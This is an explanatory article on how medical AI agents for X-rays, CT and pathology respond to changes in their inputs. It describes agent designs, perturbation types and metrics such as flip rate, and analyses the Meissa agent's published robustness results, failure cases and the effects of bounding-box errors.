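# How robust multimodal medical AI agents are to small changes in their inputs

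## What is a multimodal medical agent, and what counts as a small change to its input?

A multimodal medical agent is an AI system that answers clinical questions from images and text, and that can decide to do other things before it answers, such as run a specialist program on a scan, enlarge part of an image, or query another AI model. Researchers have built such agents for chest X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and patient records, mostly since 2024. An agent's robustness is how reliably its answers stay correct when its input changes, such as when a clinician words the question differently, a scan comes out darker, or a program reports a finding that isn't there.

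Most of these agents are built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review that mapped 557 studies, distinguishes a VLM alone from an agentic system by what each can do. A VLM can interpret an image or draft a report, while an agentic system can also call other models to detect or outline a lesion, look up records and guidelines, and combine the results. The review also found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations and old patient data, with little from working clinics.

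### One chest X-ray question, step by step

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows its chest X-ray agent handling the short request "Ground the main disease in this CXR", which means marking where the main disease appears in the chest X-ray (CXR). The agent runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that chooses which tools to call.

To find out which disease to mark, the agent first calls a classifier, a neural network that scores X-rays for 18 conditions. The classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The agent picks the condition with the higher score and passes the words "pleural effusion" to a phrase-grounding tool, which searches the image for the region that matches the text. The tool returns a bounding box, a rectangle given by the coordinates (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9). If the coordinates are fractions of the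 image's width and height, the box runs from 10% to 50% of the way across and from 70% to 90% of the way down. A third tool draws the box on the X-ray, and the agent answers that the image shows clear signs of pleural effusion.

The user then asks for an outline of the more affected lung. The agent works out from the box that this is the right lung (X-rays show the patient's right side on the left of the picture) and tells a segmentation tool to outline it. Which lung gets outlined therefore depends on the four numbers another tool gave for the box.

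*MEISSA* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) offers a notation that fits this run and most others. The state sₜ is the whole conversation up to step t, the action aₜ is what the agent does next, and the observation oₜ₊₁ is what comes back. A run is a list of triples, (s₀, a₀, o₁), (s₁, a₁, o₂) and so on. In the effusion example, s₀ holds the instructions, the X-ray and the question. The classifier call is a₀ and its scores are o₁; the grounding call is a₁ and the box is o₂; the drawing call is a₂ and the marked X-ray is o₃. The interaction depth, T, is the number of actions before the answer, so T = 3 here and T = 0 for a VLM that answers straight away.

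Each state contains all the observations before it, so a mistake in o₁ remains in the input to every later action and to the answer. If the classifier had scored atelectasis higher, the grounding tool would have received a different phrase and probably returned a different box, even if it was working correctly. Longer chains have more steps where this can happen. In *MedCTA*, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built reference solutions for 107 clinical tasks, and their annotators removed steps that looked harmless. One was a box-finding call before a check for clots in a vein, which added a possible failure without helping the diagnosis.

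### Three designs

MedRAX is an example of tool calling. The agent loops through observing, reasoning and acting until it can answer, needs to ask the user something, or runs out of time. Its tools classify, outline, ground and describe X-rays, and most of what they return is text, scores or coordinates. The central model uses a description of each tool to work with it, without retraining. MedRAX also stores tool outputs for reuse, which saves time but means that a wrong output can be used in several later steps.

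Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Ophiuchus specifically to use tools and reason with the images those tools return. It has three tools. SAM2 turns a bounding box into a mask, the exact outline of an object. BiomedParse produces a mask from a text description. A zoom function takes a box or a mask and returns an enlarged crop, with the object's contour drawn in if it started from a mask. Each returned image is numbered and added to the conversation, and later tool calls can use it instead of the original. To answer the effusion question, Ophiuchus might specify a box around the base of the right lung, get back a crop, and base its answer on the crop. The model also specifies the box that SAM2 needs, so the agent can introduce a misplaced box itself. Jiang and colleagues included BiomedParse partly for cases where the model cannot place a box reliably.

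MedRAX and Ophiuchus both run image-grounded tool chains, sequences of tool calls whose results depend on the image. The third design is a text-based multi-agent pipeline, in which several model instances take different roles and exchange written opinions. In MDAgents, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), a moderator first rates a question as low, moderate or high in complexity. Low-complexity questions go to a single model acting as a primary care doctor. For moderate ones, a recruiter picks specialists, who discuss the case over several rounds. If they disagree, the moderator reads the exchange and gives each of them feedback. High-complexity questions pass through a series of teams that write reports for one another. A final decision-maker then produces the answer. MDAgents also handles image questions, but its members communicate in prose. If one member misreads an X-ray, the others receive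 the error as a sentence such as "there is fluid at the right base", with no box or crop attached.

The designs also differ in how many actions the agent can take. Chen and colleagues trained one small model to work in all three ways and capped it at four actions for tool calling, six for reasoning with images and twelve for team discussion.

### Where a change can enter

A perturbation is a controlled change to one part of what the agent receives, with everything else held fixed. The effusion example has seven places where such a change could be made.

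| Entry point | In the example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Original image (s₀) | The chest X-ray | Lower contrast, or another patient's X-ray |
| Question (s₀) | The request to ground the main disease | "Mark the most likely disease on this X-ray" |
| Prompt format (s₀) | Layout of the instructions and output rules | The same rules in a different order |
| Wording of a tool output (o₁) | A list of conditions and scores | The same scores written as a sentence |
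| Coordinates (o₂) | The box (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) | The box moved sideways |
| Returned image (o₃) | The X-ray with the box drawn on it; in Ophiuchus, often a crop | A blank image in its place |
| Truth of a finding (o₁) | Effusion at 95% | Effusion at 5% |

Benchmarks for general-purpose agents classify input changes in a similar way. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses four entry points in a tool call: the tool's description, the user's request, the returned output and the running environment, where a call may time out. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates the place of a change from its type. It combines four places (the user's message, the written procedures, the carried-over context and the tool descriptions) with three types (missing, redundant and incorrect information), which gives twelve families. Both benchmarks draw their tasks from office work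 and everyday software, so neither has a category for a shifted box or a swapped crop. Separating place from type still applies to medicine, because a change at any one entry point can be harmless or serious.

### Preserving meaning, removing evidence, supplying false evidence

A meaning-preserving change leaves both the correct answer and the evidence for it unchanged, so a good agent should keep its answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested vision-language models on reworded chest X-ray questions, accepted a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. For example, "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" is an acceptable rewording of "Is there a pneumothorax?" The AI judge that applied this rule rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation.

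The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it preserves meaning. If the effusion box moves right by 0.02, it still covers nearly the same fluid. A move of 0.4 alters the same two numbers, but the box becomes (0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9), which lies over the other lung. The true report is now false, and the follow-up request for an outline gets the wrong organ.

Other changes remove evidence, such as when a crop comes back blank or a report leaves out a finding. The agent should notice the gap and respond, for instance by calling another tool, asking the user, or saying that it cannot tell. Its answer may justifiably change. When Xu and colleagues delete a fact that the task requires, their scoring requires the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it. MedRAX has the means to pass such a test because its loop can end in a question to the user.

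False evidence is harder, because it often looks exactly like true evidence. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that screens photographs of the eye for glaucoma by measuring part of the optic nerve. If the tool traces the wrong contour, it still returns a ratio with the usual format and apparent precision. In their tests of medical agents, such outputs turned many correct answers into wrong ones. These errors can occur without tampering. Medical tools are mostly AI models themselves, which make mistakes and contradict one another, as Huai, Yang and Li (2026) point out in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*

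How an agent should handle false evidence depends on what other evidence it has. If the classifier reports effusion at 5% while the X-ray plainly shows fluid, the right answer is still effusion, and the agent should disregard the report. If a tester swaps in another patient's X-ray, the agent may have no way to notice. The right answer is whatever the new image shows, and an agent that sticks to its old answer has failed.

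This is why a single "robustness score" across all three classes is misleading. A program that prints "no effusion" whatever it receives would score perfectly on any measure of unchanged answers. Real models show a milder version of this problem. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording the question changed the answer in 9.4% of cases for MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM without tools, and in 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model kept 85.0% of its answers and the smaller one 66.4%. A score that rewarded every unchanged answer would favour the larger model on both tests, even though keeping an answer without the X-ray suggests that the model was not using the image.

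Test results also depend on the mix of changes. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as general-purpose tool users. Typos and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%, temporary tool errors by about 30%, and misleading information about which tool to choose by about 40%. An average over these changes mostly reflects how many of each kind the testers included.

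Papers also use the word "robustness" differently. *RadAgent* (2026) defines it as reaching the right conclusion despite a misleading hint in the prompt, and reports 83.7% for its tool-using chest CT agent against 58.9% for a VLM without the tools. Kim and colleagues use the word for MDAgents' performance under different settings, such as the one that controls how random the model's output is. Neither result measures how the system would handle a reworded question.

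### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Two measures do most of the work in this field. The accuracy drop is accuracy on unchanged inputs minus accuracy on perturbed inputs, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes under a meaning-preserving change. They can disagree completely. Suppose an agent examines ten X-rays for effusion, first with the original question and then with a reworded one:

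| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Original question | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Reworded question | yes | yes | **no** | **yes** | no | no | no | **yes** | **no** | no |

The agent gets seven out of ten right both times, so the accuracy drop is zero. But four answers have changed, which is a flip rate of 40%. Cases 3 and 8 went from right to wrong, and cases 4 and 9 went from wrong to right. The accuracy drop doesn't show the two new errors because the two corrections offset them. In general, if b answers out of n go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/n, while the flip rate on yes-or-no questions is (b + c)/n. With more than two options, the flip rate can be higher because the agent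 can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern in general-purpose models without tools or images. They put long strings of nonsense words in front of exam questions. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy changed by 0.0 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points.

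A flip rate also depends on whether it is calculated by question or by rewording. If a tester rewords each of ten questions four times, and four questions flip on one rewording each, the rate is 40% by question and 10% by rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the rate by question, counting a question as flipped if any rewording gets a contradictory answer, but they give their main results by rewording. Across all their questions from a Boston hospital, MedGemma-27B flips on 10.6% of rewordings and MedGemma-4B on 6.7%. The larger model flips less often than the smaller one on the presence questions, but not across the full set.

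Some flips are not caused by the perturbation, because many models give varying answers to the same input. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked each question twenty times without the added words, estimated how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted it. Without such a baseline, or a statistical test that serves the same purpose, the flip rate includes the agent's ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of the rewording.

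## What happened when one medical agent was tested under six kinds of change?

Meissa, a small medical agent released in March 2026, can work in all three designs (tool calling, image reasoning and team discussion). Its developers changed one part of its input at a time and measured how far its accuracy fell. Few medical agents have been tested this way. The test covers several of the entry points in the effusion example.

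Newer agents are more accurate than Meissa. Meissa gets 62.8% right on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 chest X-ray questions that Fallahpour and colleagues wrote to evaluate MedRAX, while *X-Ragent* (2026) reports 71.7% for an agent with twice as many parameters. The robustness results come from one small model, and stronger models may react differently.

### How Meissa learned to use tools

Meissa starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters. Its developers first had this model answer medical questions without tools, and kept its correct answers as examples of answering directly. They passed the remaining questions to a larger model, Gemini-3-flash, which also answered without tools at first. For questions it got wrong, Gemini could then call tools or run a team discussion, with up to eight attempts per question. This produced about 40,000 trajectories, which are complete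 records of reasoning, actions and observations, and the developers trained Meissa to imitate them.

The agent itself decides whether a question needs tools. On ChestAgentBench, it answers 72% of questions directly and uses tools for the other 28%. The developers say they measured robustness only on questions where the agent used a tool, which makes sense because a change to a tool's output can't affect an answer given without tools.

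The training data also excluded every trajectory that ended in a wrong answer. It included tool errors only when Gemini still reached the right answer, so Meissa had no training examples of a bad tool result leading to a wrong answer.

A model trained by imitation might also learn that a zoom usually follows a certain kind of question, and that "yes" usually follows the zoom, without learning to read the enlarged image. Meissa's developers ran the robustness test to check whether it had learned only patterns like these.

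### The six changes

The developers compared normal runs with runs under these conditions:

- Paraphrased tool outputs, which have the same content in different words.
- Box noise, an error of ±10 pixels in the coordinates of bounding boxes.
- Blank images in place of the images that tools return.
- Random images in place of the images that tools return.
- Tools disabled, so that the agent has to answer directly (T = 0).
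- An altered prompt format.

Paraphrasing a prompt or changing its format should preserve meaning, as should a ten-pixel error in a large box. Blank images and disabled tools remove evidence, while random images supply false evidence.

Two of the benchmarks in the table below, MIMIC-CXR-VQA and ChestAgentBench, test tool calling on chest X-rays with MedRAX's tools. The other three, PathVQA (pathology images), VQA-RAD (radiology images) and SLAKE (a mixture), test reasoning with images, using zoom and segmentation tools like those of Ophiuchus. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

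| Condition | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | ChestAgentBench | PathVQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 72.0 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 67.1 |
| Paraphrased tool outputs | 71.2 (0.8) | 65.8 (0.7) | 76.7 (−1.5) | 76.6 (3.7) | 66.9 (0.2) |
| Box noise, ±10 pixels | 69.5 (2.5) | 63.1 (3.4) | 73.8 (1.4) | 77.4 (2.9) | – |
| Blank images | 64.3 (7.7) | 58.2 (8.3) | 72.0 (3.2) | 67.2 (13.1) | 62.9 (4.2) |
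| Random images | 58.6 (13.4) | 51.4 (15.1) | 56.6 (18.6) | 66.5 (13.8) | 57.8 (9.3) |
| Tools disabled | 60.1 (11.9) | 54.2 (12.3) | 72.1 (3.1) | 75.7 (4.6) | 66.3 (0.8) |
| Altered prompt format | 70.5 (1.5) | – | 73.7 (1.5) | 76.4 (3.9) | 65.5 (1.6) |

On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, the score drops increase in a fairly intuitive order. The agent loses 0.8 points with new wording, 1.5 with a new prompt format, 2.5 with box noise, 7.7 with blank images, 11.9 without its tools and 13.4 with random images. The drops on ChestAgentBench follow the same order and are slightly larger for every change except new wording. ChestAgentBench is the only one of the five benchmarks that the developers kept entirely out of the training data, so unfamiliar questions may explain part of the difference.

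Results on the image-reasoning benchmarks are less consistent. Paraphrasing the tool outputs raises accuracy by 1.5 points on PathVQA but lowers it by 3.7 points on SLAKE, a larger drop than box noise causes there. The developers report that paraphrasing lowers accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the three benchmarks, but this average combines a rise of 1.5 points with falls of 3.7 and 0.2.

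Tools also help much less on these benchmarks. Disabling them lowers the score by 2.8 points on average, against about 12 for the chest X-ray benchmarks (one of those two figures is doubtful, for reasons given below). The type of tool probably explains the difference. MedRAX's classifier and report generator are separate models trained on large collections of X-rays, and they may detect things that a 4-billion-parameter VLM misses. A zoom, by contrast, only shows the agent part of the same image again.

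### Does the agent use what its tools return?

Meissa's developers conclude that it responds to the content of its tools' outputs and has learned something more general than the templates in its training data.

The results with random images support the first half of this. Meissa's scores fell by an average of 13.9 points across the three image-reasoning benchmarks when the returned images were random, so its answers clearly depend on those images. If it had only memorised that a zoom comes before an answer, it wouldn't matter what the zoom showed.

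Averaged over the same three benchmarks, Meissa scores 74.2% when its tools return the correct images, 71.4% with no tools and 60.3% when the tools return random images. Compared with having no tools, correct images raise the score by 2.8 points and random ones lower it by 11.1. The original image is still in the conversation, so an agent could notice that the returned image doesn't belong to the case, go back to the original and score about as well as it does without tools, but Meissa mostly fails to do this.

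These numbers also roughly show how reliable the tools need to be. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of random images, Meissa would do better without its image tools once about 20% of the returned images were random (2.8 divided by 13.9). On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, where the tools contribute far more, the same calculation gives 89%. Neither figure is a safety threshold, because real tool errors are usually less extreme than a random image. But they suggest that even a tool that adds little accuracy can do a lot of harm when it fails.

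Blank images produce similar results. If Meissa recognised that a blank image was useless, it would again score about as well as it does without tools. It does so on PathVQA, scoring 72.0% with blank images and 72.1% without tools. But it scores lower with blank images than without tools on SLAKE (67.2% against 75.7%) and VQA-RAD (62.9% against 66.3%). A plausible explanation is that it treats an empty image as a sign that nothing is there.

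The second half of the developers' conclusion rests mainly on the altered prompt format, which lowers scores on the image-reasoning benchmarks by an average of 2.3 points. This cancels most of the 2.8 points that the tools add on these benchmarks, though the developers regard the drop as small. On VQA-RAD, the altered format lowers the score by 1.6 points, twice as much as removing the tools does. For team discussions, the developers mention new persona names and a different debate structure. The new debate structure goes beyond format because it changes who responds to whom. They don't describe the change for the other settings, and they give a single result per benchmark, so a different format might have lowered scores more or less.

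A separate experiment better supports the idea that Meissa learned more than surface patterns. The developers trained another version on the same trajectories with the actions shuffled. It scored 55.1% on ChestAgentBench, compared with 62.8% for Meissa and 53.3% for a version trained only on final answers, so most of the benefit of the trajectories came from their order. However, this experiment doesn't show how Meissa handles a misleading tool output.

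### Are the small drops real?

The developers trained Meissa three times with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data. They report that the standard deviation of the scores across these runs was 0.8 points on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, 1.2 on ChestAgentBench, 0.6 on PathVQA, 0.9 on SLAKE and 1.5 on VQA-RAD.

By this standard, paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the chest X-ray benchmarks. The drops of 0.8 and 0.7 points are no larger than the difference retraining the model would typically make. The drop on VQA-RAD was only 0.2 points, which is one question even if the agent used tools on all 451 questions in the benchmark.

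The two exceptions are harder to attribute to chance, since the rise on PathVQA is 2.5 times the standard deviation and the fall on SLAKE is about four times. Box noise also led to drops of about three standard deviations on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, ChestAgentBench and SLAKE. So there is reasonably good evidence that a ten-pixel error does some harm, but whether rewording is harmless depends on the benchmark.

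The standard deviations are an imperfect guide because the developers measured them on whole benchmarks, while the robustness test covers only the questions where the agent used tools, and a smaller sample is noisier. On ChestAgentBench, that is 28% of 2,500 questions, or 700, so a drop of 3.4 points is a net loss of about 24 correct answers and a drop of 0.7 points is a net loss of about five. If the change switched 70 of the 700 answers between right and wrong at random, the net loss would typically vary by about eight answers either way. A loss of 24 is well outside that range, while a loss of five is well within it. However, comparing the same trained model with and without a change removes some of the variation between seeds, so small effects could be more reliable than the standard deviations suggest. The developers could have settled this by reporting how many answers went from right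 to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

Without those counts, we can't see flips that cancel out, as in the example of the ten X-rays. Even the rise on PathVQA, if it is real, is a sign of instability, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds no evidence.

Scoring could also explain part of the SLAKE result. The benchmark includes open-ended questions, and according to the developers' instructions for this setting, grading relies mainly on string matching, so extra words can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If a reworded tool output led Meissa to write "left-sided lung" instead of "left lung", the score could fall even though the diagnosis hadn't changed.

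The paraphrase test is also weaker for image reasoning than for tool calling. When a zoom or segmentation tool returns an image, the accompanying text may be little more than an image label or the area of a region in pixels, which leaves little to reword. MedRAX's tools return written findings and answers, so the small drops on the chest X-ray benchmarks are more informative.

### Figures that do not fit together

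Several of the published figures conflict with one another or with the description of the test. The most important conflict is in the results for ChestAgentBench with tools disabled. The developers report 54.2% for this condition, supposedly on only the questions where Meissa used tools, but elsewhere they report the same figure for answering all the questions directly.

Both can't be right if the other figures are. Meissa scores 62.8% overall and 66.5% on the 28% of questions where it uses tools. Its accuracy x on the other 72% must therefore satisfy

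0.28 × 66.5 + 0.72 × x = 62.8,

which gives x ≈ 61.4%. Disabling the tools makes no difference to those questions, because Meissa already answers them directly. If accuracy on all questions without tools is 54.2%, then accuracy y on the questions that normally involve tools must satisfy

0.28 × y + 0.72 × 61.4 = 54.2,

which gives y ≈ 36%. Another of the developers' experiments points the same way: when they forced direct answers, Meissa got 38.5% of hard questions right.

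If 36% is roughly correct, disabling the tools lowers Meissa's score on ChestAgentBench by about 30 points instead of 12.3. This would also reverse one of the main findings on that benchmark, that random images do more harm than no tools, because Meissa's 51.4% with random images would be much higher than its score with no tools. The finding is still well supported for image reasoning, where the gaps are between 8.5 and 15.5 points, but for tool calling it would rest on MIMIC-CXR-VQA alone, where the gap is 1.5 points. A similar question applies to the team discussion columns, because their unperturbed scores equal the scores for the full benchmarks.

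It's also unclear what the developers blanked in the tool-calling setting. They say that image reasoning, unlike tool calling, puts new images into the conversation. MedRAX has a tool that draws boxes on X-rays, but Fallahpour and colleagues say it is for showing figures to the user. Yet Meissa scored 7.7 and 8.3 points lower with blank images. The developers attribute this to its reliance on segmentation masks and classification outputs, but the classifier returns a list of probabilities, which is text. They may have blanked masks, removed some text outputs, or even blanked the X-ray itself, and each would be a different experiment. On both chest X-ray benchmarks, Meissa scores about four points higher with "blank" images than with tools disabled, which suggests that it still received some useful tool output.

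The random images have a similar problem because the developers don't say whether they used visual noise, another patient's scan or an unrelated part of the same scan. Noise should be easy for an agent to reject, but a plausible scan from another patient is much harder.

The description of box noise leaves out even more. An error of ±10 pixels could move the whole box, resize it, or shift each edge separately, and it could be a fixed amount or a random one up to 10 pixels. In MedRAX's own example, the boxes are fractions of the image's width and height, so a tester would need the image size to convert them, and the developers don't give it. In the image-reasoning setting, the agent itself writes the zoom coordinates, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Meissa's version of the SAM2 tool takes a point instead of a box. The noise there presumably affects the agent's own request to the zoom tool.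 Ten pixels is 1% of the width of a 1,000-pixel image and 5% of a 200-pixel one, so the same ±10 pixels may be a much larger error in one image than in another.

A smaller discrepancy is that Meissa's developers list ChestAgentBench as open-ended, but Fallahpour and colleagues built it with six options per question. Random guessing would get about 17% right. Meissa scores far above that even with random images, so it is still drawing on other evidence, such as the original X-ray, the patient's history in the question or the remaining tool outputs.

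The experiment is still useful despite these problems, because the large effects appear on every benchmark and no plausible correction would make random images harmless. But it gives only weak evidence for the exact size of the tool-calling drops and for any ranking that depends on a difference of a few points.

### Where the agent failed

The developers also published individual runs, which show failures that the six conditions don't capture. In one, the patient was an 18-year-old with bronchiolitis obliterans, a disease of the small airways, whose X-ray looked normal. Meissa was asked to describe the findings and made six tool calls, none of which found anything wrong. It then described a thickened, irregular bronchus and chose the wrong answer.

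This counts against the idea that Meissa reliably bases its answers on its tools, because its answer contradicted six tool outputs that were consistent and correct. It had also made more than the four calls allowed by the instructions Gemini followed when producing the training data. The developers blame the length of the conversation, which they think made it harder for the model to track the evidence.

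The other results fit that explanation. When Meissa had to use tools on every ChestAgentBench question, its accuracy fell to 45.9%, below the 54.2% it achieved without tools. Its accuracy peaked at around 2,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word) and was lower at 4,000. Allowing unlimited tool calls raised accuracy on hard questions from 38.5% to 60.4% but lowered it on easy questions from 61.2% to 59.6%.

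A second question about the same teenager was why the X-ray looked normal. Meissa kept calling tools to search for an abnormality, and the software stopped it after 25 iterations, before it gave an answer. The question implied that there was nothing to find, so another tool call could not have helped.

Other runs went wrong because the agent relied too heavily on a tool's output. In one, Meissa was asked whether a microscope image of a fungus contained gastrointestinal tissue. It used BiomedParse to outline the tissue, and answered yes after the tool marked an area of 121,312 pixels. The same thing happened with a question about free air, where BiomedParse marked 5,192 pixels. BiomedParse can mark a region even when the target is absent, but Meissa treated the marked regions as proof that the target was present.

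Meissa also recovered well from some tool failures. In a case with a broken rib, one tool kept repeating "the patient" and another crashed, but Meissa combined a third tool's report with its own reading of the X-ray and located the fracture correctly. In another case, a tool described a ventilator and a pulse oximeter that weren't there. Two other tools found the X-ray clear, and Meissa rejected the false report. When repeated zooming on a pathology slide produced a crop too small to save, Meissa switched to a different tool and got the answer right.

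The developers report that Meissa recovered from tool errors in 10 of 14 cases on ChestAgentBench, or 71%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%. The rate for all tool errors could be lower, since the developers counted only cases they classed as recoverable. Most of the recoveries followed an obvious failure, such as a crash or nonsense text. But Meissa accepted the false regions from BiomedParse, which looked like normal output.

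### A later test on CT scans

Some of the same researchers later tested Meissa on abdominal CT in *DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), using 10,000 multiple-choice questions about organs and tumours, with a limit of eight steps per question. Meissa scored 38.2% without tools. With tools that could only return crops and look up medical facts, its score fell to 31.5%, even though the crops were correct.

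For example, when asked for the volume of a right kidney, Meissa guessed between 170 and 190 cubic centimetres without tools. The true figure was 203. Given a cropped image, it estimated the kidney's length and width, applied the ellipsoid formula and got about 105, lower than any of the four options. The crop was accurate, but it led the model to attempt a calculation it couldn't do reliably. Image tools had raised scores by a few points on the earlier benchmarks, so their value depends heavily on what the question asks for.

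Tools that returned measurements from expert outlines helped more, raising the score to 46.0%. But Meissa hit the eight-step limit on 23.2% of questions. In one case it had both values it needed by the fourth step, then outlined the same organs again and took irrelevant measurements until it ran out of steps. After Chen and colleagues trained it further on 20,000 examples of correct tool use for this benchmark, the share of runs that hit the limit fell to 0.3% and accuracy rose to 63.8%. The repeated steps therefore seem to be a training fault that developers can largely fix, at least for familiar types of question.

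This retrained version was also tested with realistic tool errors, using measurements from TotalSegmentator, an automatic segmentation program, instead of from expert outlines. Its accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, though this may understate the effect of the errors because results for some lesion questions may have relied partly on fallback values. On 12 types of question about whole organs, the agent kept 85% of the benefit of expert measurements.

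Artificial noise did much more damage to a different agent, which ran on the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B. Chen and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 10% to each measurement that the agent's tools returned. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 39.6% on questions that asked for a measurement, and from 52.3% to 45.5% on questions that required a medical judgement. The comparison is approximate, because they ran the noisy version on about 850 questions and the normal one on over 7,700. Still, it makes sense that measurement questions suffered more, since their answer options could be as little as 3% apart and a 10% error easily leads to the wrong one. Medical judgements often depend on wider ranges. A spleen counts as moderately enlarged anywhere between 500 and 800 cubic centimetres, so most errors of that size would not change the grade of a spleen measuring 621.

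## How much does an error in a bounding box matter?

Ten-pixel errors in Meissa's boxes lowered its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points, depending on the benchmark. These figures are averages over boxes of all sizes and different uses. An agent can read a box as four numbers, look at the part of the image inside it, or pass it to a segmentation tool, and the same error has a different effect in each case.

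When the agent only reads the numbers, most small errors don't change its answer. In the effusion example, the agent used the box to work out which lung was more affected, and an error of 3% of the image's width would almost certainly not have changed its choice. But for a small nodule next to the spine, the same error could put the box on the other side of the midline, and the agent would name the wrong lung.

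When the agent looks at a crop, an error in the bounding box can cut off part of the finding. A margin helps, because a crop with ten spare pixels on every side still contains the whole finding after a ten-pixel shift. But it also makes the finding smaller within the crop, which reduces the benefit of zooming in.

Crops cause another problem because the same coordinates mark a different region in each crop. In one run, Chen and colleagues asked their starting model, before training it as an agent, whether an image showed Krukenberg tumours (cancers that have spread to the ovaries) on both sides. The model zoomed in on the left side, then applied the same coordinates to the resulting crop another five times. It never looked at the right side or gave an answer. The trained version, Meissa, largely avoids this.

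A segmentation tool uses both the box and the image, so it can produce a good mask from a poor box or a bad mask from a nearly perfect one. Most measurements of box error come from tests of these tools without an agent.

### Ten pixels on boxes of different sizes

Suppose a square box with sides of s pixels fits a finding exactly, and an error moves it d pixels across and d pixels down. The old and new boxes share a square with sides of s − d, so

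IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²).

The table gives the results for d = 10 and for two other ten-pixel errors, one moving every edge outwards and the other inwards. The figure in brackets is the share of the original box that the new box still covers.

| Side of the box | Shifted across and down | Every edge moved out | Every edge moved in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 0.29 (44%) | 0.36 (100%) | 0.11 (11%) |
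| 100 pixels | 0.68 (81%) | 0.69 (100%) | 0.64 (64%) |
| 400 pixels | 0.91 (95%) | 0.91 (100%) | 0.90 (90%) |

On a chest X-ray 1,000 pixels wide, a one-centimetre nodule is roughly 30 pixels wide and a lung is roughly 400, so the same error removes more than half of the nodule but almost none of the lung. IoU also doesn't show whether a crop cuts off part of the finding. Shifting the 100-pixel box gives nearly the same IoU as enlarging it, but the shifted box loses a fifth of the finding and the enlarged one loses nothing.

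Resizing the image also changes how much an error of a given number of pixels matters. If software shrinks an X-ray from 3,000 pixels across to 1,000, a 90-pixel nodule becomes a 30-pixel one. A ten-pixel shift before the shrinking gives an IoU of 0.65, and the same shift afterwards gives 0.29. Coordinates written as fractions of the image avoid this problem because they stay the same at any resolution, but they can introduce rounding errors. The box coordinates in MedRAX's published example have one decimal place. If the tool does round that coarsely, rounding can move an edge by up to 5% of the image's width, which is 50 pixels on a 1,000-pixel image.

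### What a segmentation tool does with an imprecise box

The best-known tools for turning a box into a mask belong to the SAM (Segment Anything Model) family, which was built for everyday photographs. MedSAM is a version trained on over a million medical images. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) gave MedSAM boxes that were too large, lengthening the sides by an average of 20 to 200 pixels on images resized to 1,024 by 1,024. They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. Dice runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial overlap a higher score than IoU does. For example, an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

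| Images | Area added at 20 pixels | Area added at 200 pixels | Dice, exact box | Dice, 20 pixels | Dice, 100 pixels | Dice, 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (PH2) | 7% | 72% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 12% | 152% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Breast ultrasound (BUSI) | 19% | 271% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mammograms (CBIS-DDSM) | 64% | 1,328% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

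The datasets rank in the order expected from how much the extra pixels enlarge their boxes. Mammogram lesions are small, so 200 extra pixels produce a box with about 14 times the original area, and MedSAM's masks become nearly useless. MedSAM also scores lower on mammograms when the boxes are exact, so lesion size isn't the only cause. More surprisingly, a slightly loose box gives better masks than an exact one on all four datasets, probably because MedSAM's training included imprecise boxes.

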